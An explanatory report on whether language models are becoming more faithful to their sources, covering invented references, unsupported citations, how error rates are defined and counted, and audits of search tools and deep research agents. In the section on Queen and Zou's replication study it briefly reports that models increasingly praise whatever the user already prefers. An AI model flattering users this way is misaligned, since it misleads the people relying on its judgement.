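# Is AI getting more faithful to its sources? Trends and forecasts for citations, quotations and grounded answers

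## What does it mean for a model to be faithful to its sources, and how are errors counted?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a few letters at a time, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Many people now give these programs a contract or a stack of papers, or let them search the web, and ask for an answer with references and perhaps a few exact quotations. Grounded faithfulness is the degree to which a source supports everything the model writes based on it.

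Companies and academics publish many figures on how faithful models are to their sources, but comparing these figures over time is not a reliable way to tell whether models are improving. The figures rarely count the same kind of error, and even when they do, they often use different denominators.

### Truth, support and memory

These errors are usually called "hallucinations". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) recount in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that early research on machine-written text used the word for output that strayed from a supplied source. It now also covers false claims about the world, faulty logic, and even answers in which the model says it is unsure. Kim and colleagues reviewed the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% reserved the word for confident or plausible errors. Of 24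 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed doubt, but only four said their own paper had done so.

The word "faithful" conflates three questions: whether a statement is true, whether the source supports it, and whether the model could have produced the fact closed-book, meaning without a document or search.

Faithfulness to a source is different from truth. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that reads a document dating Google's founding to 2001, then answers 1998. The answer is true but unfaithful. It helps someone who wants to know about Google, but someone proofreading the document would miss the mistake. An answer can also be faithful but false. Shao (2025) opens *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an essay on AI errors, with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above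 search results, repeated an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

Most products use retrieval to try to make the model rely less on memory. A search engine or database selects documents that look relevant, and the software gives the model their text along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an audit of AI tools for legal research, illustrates this with the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the US school segregation ruling. Without retrieval, or "closed-book", the model has only what it retained from training, which may be little for an obscure case. With retrieval, it can take the year from a court record if the search found the right one.

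A model that does well on one of these tasks may do poorly on another. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored models separately on closed-book questions, questions that need a web search, questions about images, and long answers drawn from a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on the closed-book questions and 36.2% on the document task, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 62.1%. Their headline scores, which average all four tests, are within a point of each other.

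Checking thousands of answers against their sources by hand takes too long, so most such tests rely on an automated judge, another model that receives the answer, the source or a reference answer, and a written criterion, and returns a verdict. Judges make mistakes, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would depend heavily on the criterion. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) compared two criteria in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Under what they call reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim the reference doesn't support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific claim that is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference therefore fails the first criterion but passes the second.

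Valjakka and colleagues tried both criteria on 300 answers that a small model, Mistral-7B, had given to general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. A human annotator, marking for truth, failed 153. GPT-5.4 as judge failed 297 when told to check for support and 176 when told to check for truth, so its "hallucination rate" for the same answers was 99% or 59%, depending on the criterion. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 163 and 157 respectively, so it seems to have applied the support criterion much more loosely. The researchers point out that the strict reading would be appropriate for a summary of a document.

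Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use "faithful" in a different sense, for whether the model relied on the document it cites. A model asked for the capital of Germany may produce "Berlin" from memory, then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. They found this in up to 57% of citations. Such citations still meet the definition of grounded faithfulness above, which only requires the document to support the claim.

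### A ladder of errors

An invented paper, Pruett and Dunne (2019), reports a trial of blue-light-filtering glasses on 212 hospital nurses. Its main finding reads: "Night-shift nurses fell asleep nine minutes sooner; day-shift nurses showed no change." A user asks a model whether the glasses help nurses sleep. The model can get the citation wrong in at least five ways, which range roughly from crude to subtle.

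| Error | In the example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The model cites "Pruett and Salo (2021)", which does not exist | A catalogue search |
| Wrong details | The model cites the real trial but dates it 2016, or gives an identifier that leads to another paper | Comparing the reference with the catalogue entry |
| Unsupported citation | The model cites the trial for a claim that the glasses reduce medication errors, which Pruett and Dunne never measured | Reading the paper |
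| Altered quotation | The model puts "fell asleep nineteen minutes sooner" in quotation marks | Searching the paper for the exact words |
| Overstatement | The model writes that the glasses help nurses fall asleep sooner, and leaves out the day-shift result | Reading the paper closely, and some judgement |

A model's error rate depends on which of these errors are counted. The audit *Hallucination-Free?* quotes the publisher LexisNexis advertising "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents. *Hallucination-Free?* argues that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be free of hallucinations. It defines a hallucination as any answer that is false or that relies on a source that doesn't support it.

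Researchers disagree most plainly about how to count wrong details. *CiteAudit* (2026), a test of reference checking, treats a wrong venue, year or identifier as a form of hallucination. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which re-audited the reference lists of AI survey papers, counts real works with faulty identifiers as "metadata errors", separate from fabrications. It found 41 of these errors. In 30, the identifier led to a different work. Two others involved identifiers that a publisher displays but never registered, so the citing author was hardly at fault. A wrong identifier could therefore raise the hallucination rate in the first study without adding to the fabrication count in the second.

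Real cases often involve several kinds of error. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods (Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*) and sorts the falsehoods into fabricated, falsely quoted and misrepresented material. *Mata v. Avianca* is a 2023 New York case famous because lawyers filed precedents that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's entry for it lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

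People agree less about what counts as an error towards the bottom of the table. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sorted faulty citations of real papers into nine categories, including wrong numbers, over-generalisation, and evidence that covers only part of the claim. When their annotators labelled the same items independently, agreement was 0.76 on one batch and 0.63 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those are respectable figures for this sort of work, but two careful readers would still label some cases differently. Human authors are often inaccurate too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals which found that 25.4% of references failed to support the author's statement, with 11.9% seriously wrong.

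### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard measures for answers with citations come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Here is a five-sentence answer about the invented glasses.

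| Sentence | What it cites | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruett and Dunne tested the glasses on 212 nurses. | The trial | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| Night-shift nurses fell asleep nine minutes sooner, and a pair costs about $30. | The trial; a shop's page | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
| The glasses also reduce medication errors. | The trial | No | 0 of 1 |
| Some hospitals hand them out free. | A news story; a page about sunglasses | Yes, from the news story | 1 of 2 |
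| Night work is hard on sleep. | Nothing | No | None |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations do their job, so precision is 67%.

The second sentence shows the rule for partial support. Neither page covers the whole sentence, but together they do, so Liu, Zhang and Liang give credit for both. If one page had covered the whole sentence by itself, a second page that supported only part of it would have earned no credit. The last sentence needs a source even though hardly anyone would dispute it, because they require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic". They exempt only things like the system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

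Both measures are needed, because a model that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. Both can also change with the unit being counted. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted whole sentences. If the second sentence is instead split into its two claims, one about sleep and one about price, recall for the same answer becomes four out of six, or 67%.

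### Per claim or per answer

The choice of unit matters even more when the report is of an error rate. Suppose each claim in an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, and that errors strike independently. Then an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99^30). If a newer model halves the error rate to 0.5% per claim but writes answers twice as long, the chance is still 26% (1 − 0.995^60). Its developer can truthfully say that errors per claim have halved, but a reader who wants an answer with no errors is no better off. The reader does get twice as much material for the same average number of errors.

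Independence is a generous assumption. A model that misreads one table may get five claims wrong together, and errors that bunch like this leave more answers clean than the formula predicts. Evaluators also tend to change the definition of an error when they change the unit. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanied the GPT-5 models in 2025, shows both rates, and its per-answer bars cover only "major" errors:

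| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |

At about seven and a half claims per answer, the formula would have predicted some error in 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers. The gap between that and 4.8% presumably comes mostly from leaving out minor errors, and partly from bunching. A convenient way to compare generations is the error ratio, the newer model's error rate divided by the older one's on the same test. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking it is 0.35 by claims and 0.22 by answers, so the improvement is either nearly threefold or more than fourfold. (The chart is also about truth, with web browsing switched on, and leaves open whether the cited pages supported the claims.)

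The document task in the FACTS suite is stricter, since a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. A model could satisfy this rule by giving answers too vague to be useful, so Cheng and colleagues have their judges fail such answers too. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is faithful to a financial report but useless to someone who asked for the reasons.

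Abstentions, where the model declines to answer, should be counted separately. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives closed-book results for two small models. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, the figures were 22%, 26% and 52%. The newer model was slightly less accurate but made just over a third as many errors, almost entirely because it abstained more often.

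Some error rates are published without the number of items tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a "response-level hallucination rate" as the share of answers that contain any error. It measures this on conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, and the company warns that the results will look far worse than ordinary use. The launch announcement for Astra also gave a hallucination rate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to show that this rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. The previous model's rate changed from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", which is about the size of Astra's rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, noted that the system card doesn't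 give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way with 500 items, and about 0.6 with 5,000.

### Newer is not the same as larger

Comparisons between model generations can also mislead because people often lump together three separate things as progress: scale, release date and reasoning length. Scale means the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training data, and the computing power used in training. Reasoning length is the amount of working a model writes out before it answers.

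OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* covers a family of models released together in August 2025, including full-size, mini and nano versions. One of them, gpt-5-thinking-pro, is gpt-5-thinking with extra computing power when it answers. Among the models that Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested, Qwen-3.6 has 35 billion parameters and the older Qwen-3.5 has 397 billion, so if Qwen-3.6 makes fewer citation errors, greater size can't be the reason.

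## Do models still invent sources that do not exist?

The best recent models rarely invent references when asked for a short literature review on a general topic. In early 2023, more than half of the works that the free version of ChatGPT listed in such reviews did not exist. But in a 2026 test on biomedical references, even the best of 26 models gave a fabricated reference in about a tenth of its responses.

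### The 2023 baseline

The longest comparison starts with *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023). In April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, write papers on 42 topics typical of first-year university writing courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers cited 636 works. Walters and Wilder searched for every one in Google Scholar, library catalogues and publishers' websites. If they still couldn't find a work, they browsed the journal issue where it should have been.

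They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched, or nearly matched, those of an actual publication. A real article cited with the wrong journal name was therefore a citation error, not a fabrication.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated books | 23% | 8% |
| Fabricated book chapters | 70% | 70% |
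| Real references with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

A reference from GPT-4 was 0.33 times as likely to be fabricated as one from GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works in each paper, so its papers contained 1.8 fabricated references on average, compared with 2.9 for GPT-3.5, a ratio of 0.61.

Almost all of the invented articles carried the name of a real journal. Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, told Nature that references assembled from parts of real publications are "Frankenstein" citations.

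The 55% figure depends on the topics and the prompt as well as the model. Walters and Wilder list six earlier studies of ChatGPT, mostly medical, in which the fabricated share ranged from 17% to 94%. Their comparison of the two models is more reliable because both received the same prompts in the same week. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites another early comparison, by Agrawal and colleagues, in which error rates fell from over 70% with GPT-3 to under 50% with GPT-4.

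### The same prompts in 2026

Two Stanford researchers, Queen and Zou (2026), have since repeated the test on newer models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, they checked whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held for 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, Queen and Zou repeated the original setup and expressed the result as a relative effect size, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared. They then fitted a trend line to the results by model release date and took its value at 30 September 2026. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) persisted and 3 (6%) had grown stronger. The expired findings are mostly failures of capability, such as miscounting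 letters or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. One finding that grew stronger is that models tend to praise whatever the user already prefers.

Fabricated references are among the expired findings, but that label still allows for some fabrication. If the effect is simply the share of references that are fake, a fifth of the original 55% is 11%. The label is also based on a trend line, so individual models can go on fabricating after a finding has expired. In a more encouraging case study on references, Queen and Zou sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and report that recent models "rarely output fabricated citations, though some models still do". *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a newsletter post about the study, describes the current frontier as "at or approaching zero".

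The fall from 55% to almost nothing is much larger than the slight drop that striking results often show when someone repeats the experiment. Still, the test has become easy. Its topics are broad, so a model can choose from thousands of real works, and the topics have been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them. A model with a search engine can also look up a work before citing it, which ChatGPT couldn't do when Walters and Wilder ran their test. A low rate of invented sources with search switched on is therefore weak evidence about what a model remembers.

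A very low rate is also hard to tell from zero. Suppose a model writes all 42 reviews with ten references in each, and all 420 works exist. At 95% confidence, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as 0.7%, or one fake in every 140 references. At that rate, many doctoral theses would contain a fake reference.

### Fabricated, or merely wrong?

Some of the figures published between 2023 and 2026 look much worse than this, partly because they combine invented works with faulty references to real ones. Mallett (2025) reported on research from Deakin University under the headline "Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time". The researchers had GPT-4o write six literature reviews about depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Of its 176 references, 35 (20%) were fabricated, 64 were real works with errors such as a wrong date or page number, and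 77 were correct. The "more than half" in the headline includes both the fabricated references and the real works with errors.

The invented references in that study were also hard to catch with a quick check. More than 94% came with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles. Of those DOIs, 64% led to real papers on unrelated subjects, so a reader who only checked that the link worked would have missed the error.

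A larger test, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked the default version of ChatGPT-5 for references on topics from the clinical guidelines of American orthopaedic surgeons. It found that 195 of the 2,736 references were fabricated.

| Test | Model | References | Fabricated | Correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 222 | 55% | about 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% | about 62% |
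| Deakin study, from Mallett | GPT-4o | 176 | 20% | 44% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 | 7% | under 50% |

The results in this table don't show a reliable trend. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) criticizes many studies of invented references for covering only a few models under conditions that aren't comparable, and the studies here are a good example. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is well within sampling error, which is about four points either way for GPT-4 and six for GPT-4o. The 7% for ChatGPT-5 is not clear evidence of progress, because an earlier study found that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, fabricated 7.9% of 2,556 references on questions from a hip-fracture guideline. The ChatGPT-5 researchers make this comparison too, but warn that the two studies differed in their prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions.

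The last column hardly suggests steady improvement either, though the criteria became stricter. The orthopaedic test checked seven details of each reference, including the paper's number in the medical database PubMed, and a reference failed if any detail was missing or incorrect. By that standard, only 8% of the queries produced a list with no mistakes.

Publication delays make the problem look worse than it is, because new studies often test models that many users have already stopped using. GPT-4o was about 18 months old when the Deakin results appeared, which is fairly typical. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 474 days old when the results came out. Of the publications from 2026, 69% tested a model that was at least a year old.

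### Where models still invent references

Some models released in 2026 still invent sources. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested five of them, and 35.3% of their responses were fabrications, while only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Because these models are so recent, publication delays can't explain the results. Across all 26 models tested, the fabricated share ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

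These figures are compatible with Queen and Zou's. One likely reason they differ is how freely the models could choose what to cite. A model writing about Stonehenge can stick to a few famous books, but the biomedical test used set passages, and a model may not know a suitable paper for a particular passage. The choice of models also matters, because an average over five models can be poor even if one or two are good. The researchers say that no single rate describes language models as a class. They also tested some models on more passages than others, so small differences between models mean little.

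The wording of the request also matters. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft's Copilot write academic documents under looser and stricter citation rules. Stricter rules came with more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such rules, unsupported claims were the more common fault. The experiment covered only 36 documents, and its measure does not separate invented works from wrong details. Even so, it suggests that demanding more citations may not make an answer more trustworthy.

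In one setting, newer models invent more sources than older ones. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) gave research-level mathematics to models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen), without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more works than their 2025 predecessors. Fake references per answer rose in all four pairs of older and newer models, and several-fold in three of them. The share of references that were fake did not rise in every pair, so part of the increase came from citing more.

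ResearchMath hypothesizes that the models picked up this habit while learning to use search tools. During training, a model that can search learns that a good answer contains papers, books and web addresses. Without search, it may keep citing in the same style and make up what it would have looked up. The cause is uncertain because the older and newer models also differ in size, data and training methods. If the hypothesis is right, a test without search could exaggerate how often people see invented references in a product that has search, while remaining a fair guide for people who run a downloaded model offline.

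Queen and Zou's results show that invention has faded less in some areas than in others. They class both hallucinations in niche subjects and invented package names as weakened, which by their definition means that more than a fifth of the original effect remained in September 2026. Packages are ready-made pieces of software that programmers download and build into their own programs. Their names, like references, are easy to compose from familiar parts, and a model writing code will sometimes call for a package that doesn't exist. This can be more dangerous than a fake reference, because an attacker can publish malicious software under the invented name and wait for someone to install it.

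### Why the rate fell

Better recall is the most likely explanation for the fall in invented sources between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since neither model could search the web in Walters and Wilder's test. This would also explain why GPT-4 rarely invented books, whose titles and authors appear on many web pages, but invented 16 of the 23 book chapters it cited, since far fewer pages mention individual chapters. The biomedical test provides some support too, because wherever a developer had supplied models of different sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Models that anyone could download did not do clearly better or worse than the others.

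Search offers another way to avoid inventing references, but *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* points out that the model still writes out each reference itself and may corrupt the details. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay describes a design in which the model writes only an identification number after each claim. Ordinary software then checks that the number belongs to a document the search returned, and replaces it with the full reference from the database. Because the model never writes an author or a title, it has almost no opportunity to invent one, though it can still attach a real paper to a claim the paper doesn't support.

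Products that leave the writing to the model make more errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on 931 papers from four scientific disciplines. The models had to write entries in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists, and the researchers scored nine fields in each entry. The papers included well-known ones, rarely cited ones, and ones that came out after the models' training data ended. The models couldn't have memorised papers in the last group, so correct entries for those had to come from search. Errors in individual fields were widespread even with search. Search may therefore be better at preventing invented works than wrong details.

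Declining to answer also lowers the fabrication rate, but only two of the 26 models in the biomedical test ever did so. One was Claude Opus 4.8, which had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses. It answered only about half the time, so roughly one in five of the references it gave was fake. This helps users who would otherwise have to check every entry, because they get fewer fakes, but users who want a complete bibliography get only about half of one.

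Abstention probably matters less in the literature-review test, because the prompt demands at least five sources. A model could still be cautious by citing only works it is sure of, which would be hard to distinguish from better recall from the outside. To separate these causes, researchers could run several generations of models on the same requests, with search on and off, and count refusals separately. Better recall is a good explanation for the early fall from 55% to 18%, but without such an experiment, any mixture of recall, search and caution could explain the later fall to nearly zero.

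## When the source is real, does it support the claim?

When a recent model gets a citation wrong, the source usually exists but doesn't support the claim. Unsupported citations were already common in early 2023, in products that linked to real web pages. They now make up a larger share of citation errors mainly because invented sources have become much rarer. It is hard to tell how much the rate of unsupported citations has fallen, because nearly every study uses its own questions and its own judge.

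### Search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues devised citation recall and citation precision, and first used them to test four search products that answered in prose with links: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. In February and March 2023 they sent each product 1,450 queries. Some were old Google searches ("what is the use of tap and die"), some came from Reddit ("Why is a circle 360 degrees and not 100 degrees?"), and others were essay questions such as "Should wealth be inheritable?" Raters compared each sentence in the answers with the pages it linked to. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, identifies the raters as workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace.

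On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. A reader who clicked on a citation therefore had about a one-in-four chance of finding a page that didn't support the sentence.

One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet" and linked to a NASA page. The page exists and is about Webb and an exoplanet, but it reports that researchers used the telescope to confirm that a planet was there, which is a different achievement. Someone who asked because they knew little about astronomy would probably not have noticed the difference.

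The answers that raters found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so readers couldn't judge an answer's citations by how good the answer seemed. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some products copied closely from the pages they cited. Copying produces accurate citations, but also sentences that don't quite fit the question.

This audit complicates the idea that errors have shifted from invented sources to real sources that don't support the claim. Both faults existed at the same time in different products. In the same spring, more than half of the references that GPT-3.5 produced without a search engine were invented. Part of the apparent shift since then comes from chatbots gaining search, and with it the typical fault of search products.

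### Medical answers and news excerpts

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automated system for checking citations in medical answers. It splits an answer into statements and has a model judge whether the cited pages support each one. Wu and colleagues ran it on seven models and 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its responses were not fully supported. Doctors who independently assessed the material reached similar results.

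The two figures for GPT-4o show that unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7^5), but about half were. The other answers must often have had several unsupported statements, perhaps because the search found a poor page and the model built the whole answer around it. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has good reason to distrust the others.

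In *AI Search Has A Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, tested eight AI search tools on excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article among its first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered incorrectly more than 60% of the time. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. ChatGPT's search tool misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses.

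The 60% figure comes from asking these tools to trace a passage back to its article, which is a different task from writing a sentence with the article at hand. It doesn't mean that 60% of their ordinary citations were wrong. If a tool never found the article, its answer doesn't show how faithfully it would have used it. The study does show that tools with search were still inventing links as of March 2025. Of the 200 links that Grok 3 gave, 154 led to error pages.

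### Deep research agents

A "deep research" agent spends several minutes or longer searching the web and reading pages, then writes a long report with dozens of citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others began selling such agents in late 2024 and 2025.

Audits of these agents give very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews several, including DeepResearch Bench and DRACO. In DeepResearch Bench (2025), a set of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with search. DRACO (2026) draws 100 tasks in ten fields from real use of Perplexity. The agents it tested were weakest on citation quality and factual accuracy, and the best system scored only 65% on citations. That score doesn't mean that 35% of the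 citations were bad, because DRACO graders mark against a list of criteria with penalties. A third audit, DeepTRACE (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025), found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%.

Two audits of similar products in the same year reached different results: one found accuracy of 78% to 94%, and the other found 40% to 80%. That gap is much larger than any improvement one could expect from a new model release. A later audit that reported 85% could be good or bad news, depending on which of the two it resembled.

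Most of these audits also measure only one of the two faults. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that existing tests of deep research check whether a source supports the claim, but not whether the web address is real. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checks both on the same citations, so it tests more directly whether unsupported citations now outnumber invented ones. It gave agents unanswered biomedical questions and audited 4,863 of the identifiers they cited, such as clinical trial registration numbers. Only about 35 identifiers, or 0.7%, were fabricated. But 15.9% of 4,649 real citations, or about 740, pointed to a record that didn't support the claim, which is roughly 20 for every fabricated one.

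One model pulled the average down. Two of the models, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, gave real identifiers more than 99.5% of the time, but GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did so 84.7% of the time. Judging by the margin of error, GLM-5.1 seems to have contributed only about 150 of the citations. If so, it produced around two thirds of the fabrications. Most of its fabrications were trial numbers that it supplied from memory instead of looking them up.

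A real source can end up beside the wrong claim at many points in a long report, because the agents that write these reports often divide the work. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which one model writes a plan, several others do the research and write short notes, and another turns everything into a report. The plan usually has no citations, so statements taken from it come without a source. Each note numbers its references separately, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another, and the final model can mix them up even if it reads every note correctly. It can also accurately repeat a note that misdescribes a page, and making the final model more careful wouldn't fix that error.

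### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how the two faults relate. They designed their test, *HalluHard*, to stay difficult for models with search, and they argue that older tests have become too easy. GPT-5-thinking with search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, an estimated 3% of which are faulty.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the *Hallucination-Free?* audit of legal research tools. Half of the research questions concern well-known papers with over 1,000 citations, and half concern obscure ones with 5 to 30. Another model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

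To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based fields and drew five claims at random from each answer, for up to 1,500 claims per field. An automated judge searched the web for each cited source and opened the full text, including PDFs. It then checked whether the source existed and the model had cited it correctly (the reference check), and whether the source supported the claim (the content check). A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination.

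In one example of a content failure, a model wrote that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. That paper requires questions whose answers do *not* change over time, but a reader who checked only the title would have missed the error.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checked them for nonexistent software packages and functions, and failed the whole answer if it found one. The average in the last row below therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate.

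| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the average rate for both models, and halved it for Opus 4.5. Two of the eight individual rates rose, by 2.1 points in law for GPT-5.2-thinking and by 3.3 points in programming for Opus 4.5, but both rises are small enough to be chance. With about 1,500 claims on each side, chance could produce a difference of 3 or 4 points in law, and with 600 programming answers it could produce a difference of 5. These two results show at most that search didn't clearly help in those cases.

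For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two checks separately. A claim fails overall if it fails either check, so subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall failure rate gives the share of all claims that had a good reference but still failed.

| Share of all claims, research questions | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
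| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

With search, bad references fell by more than three quarters for both models. Among claims with a good reference, the share without support also fell, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5. The share of all claims that had a good reference but no support hardly changed for GPT-5.2-thinking, because search also gave it many more good references, so more citations could fail in this way.

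Unsupported claims rose as a share of all errors, from 63% to 88% for GPT-5.2-thinking, even though each good reference became more reliable. A report that "most citation errors are now misattributions" could therefore be accurate even if citations had improved.

The difference between the two models may be due more to the sources they read than to how accurately they represent them. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopaedic sources. Encyclopaedia articles are easier to open and represent correctly. They may also be worse sources for a specialist, but a test of whether sources support claims doesn't penalise that.

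#### Why later answers are worse

In the fields that require citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own earlier mistakes, and it tends to build on them. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared later. That explains some of the rise, but follow-up questions may also lead towards more obscure details. In programming the rate fell, because conversations there usually narrow from "build X" to "fix this function", which gives the model fewer chances to invent things.

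Deep research products and long chats may therefore do worse than single-question tests suggest. Starting a new conversation after finding a false reference is an easy precaution.

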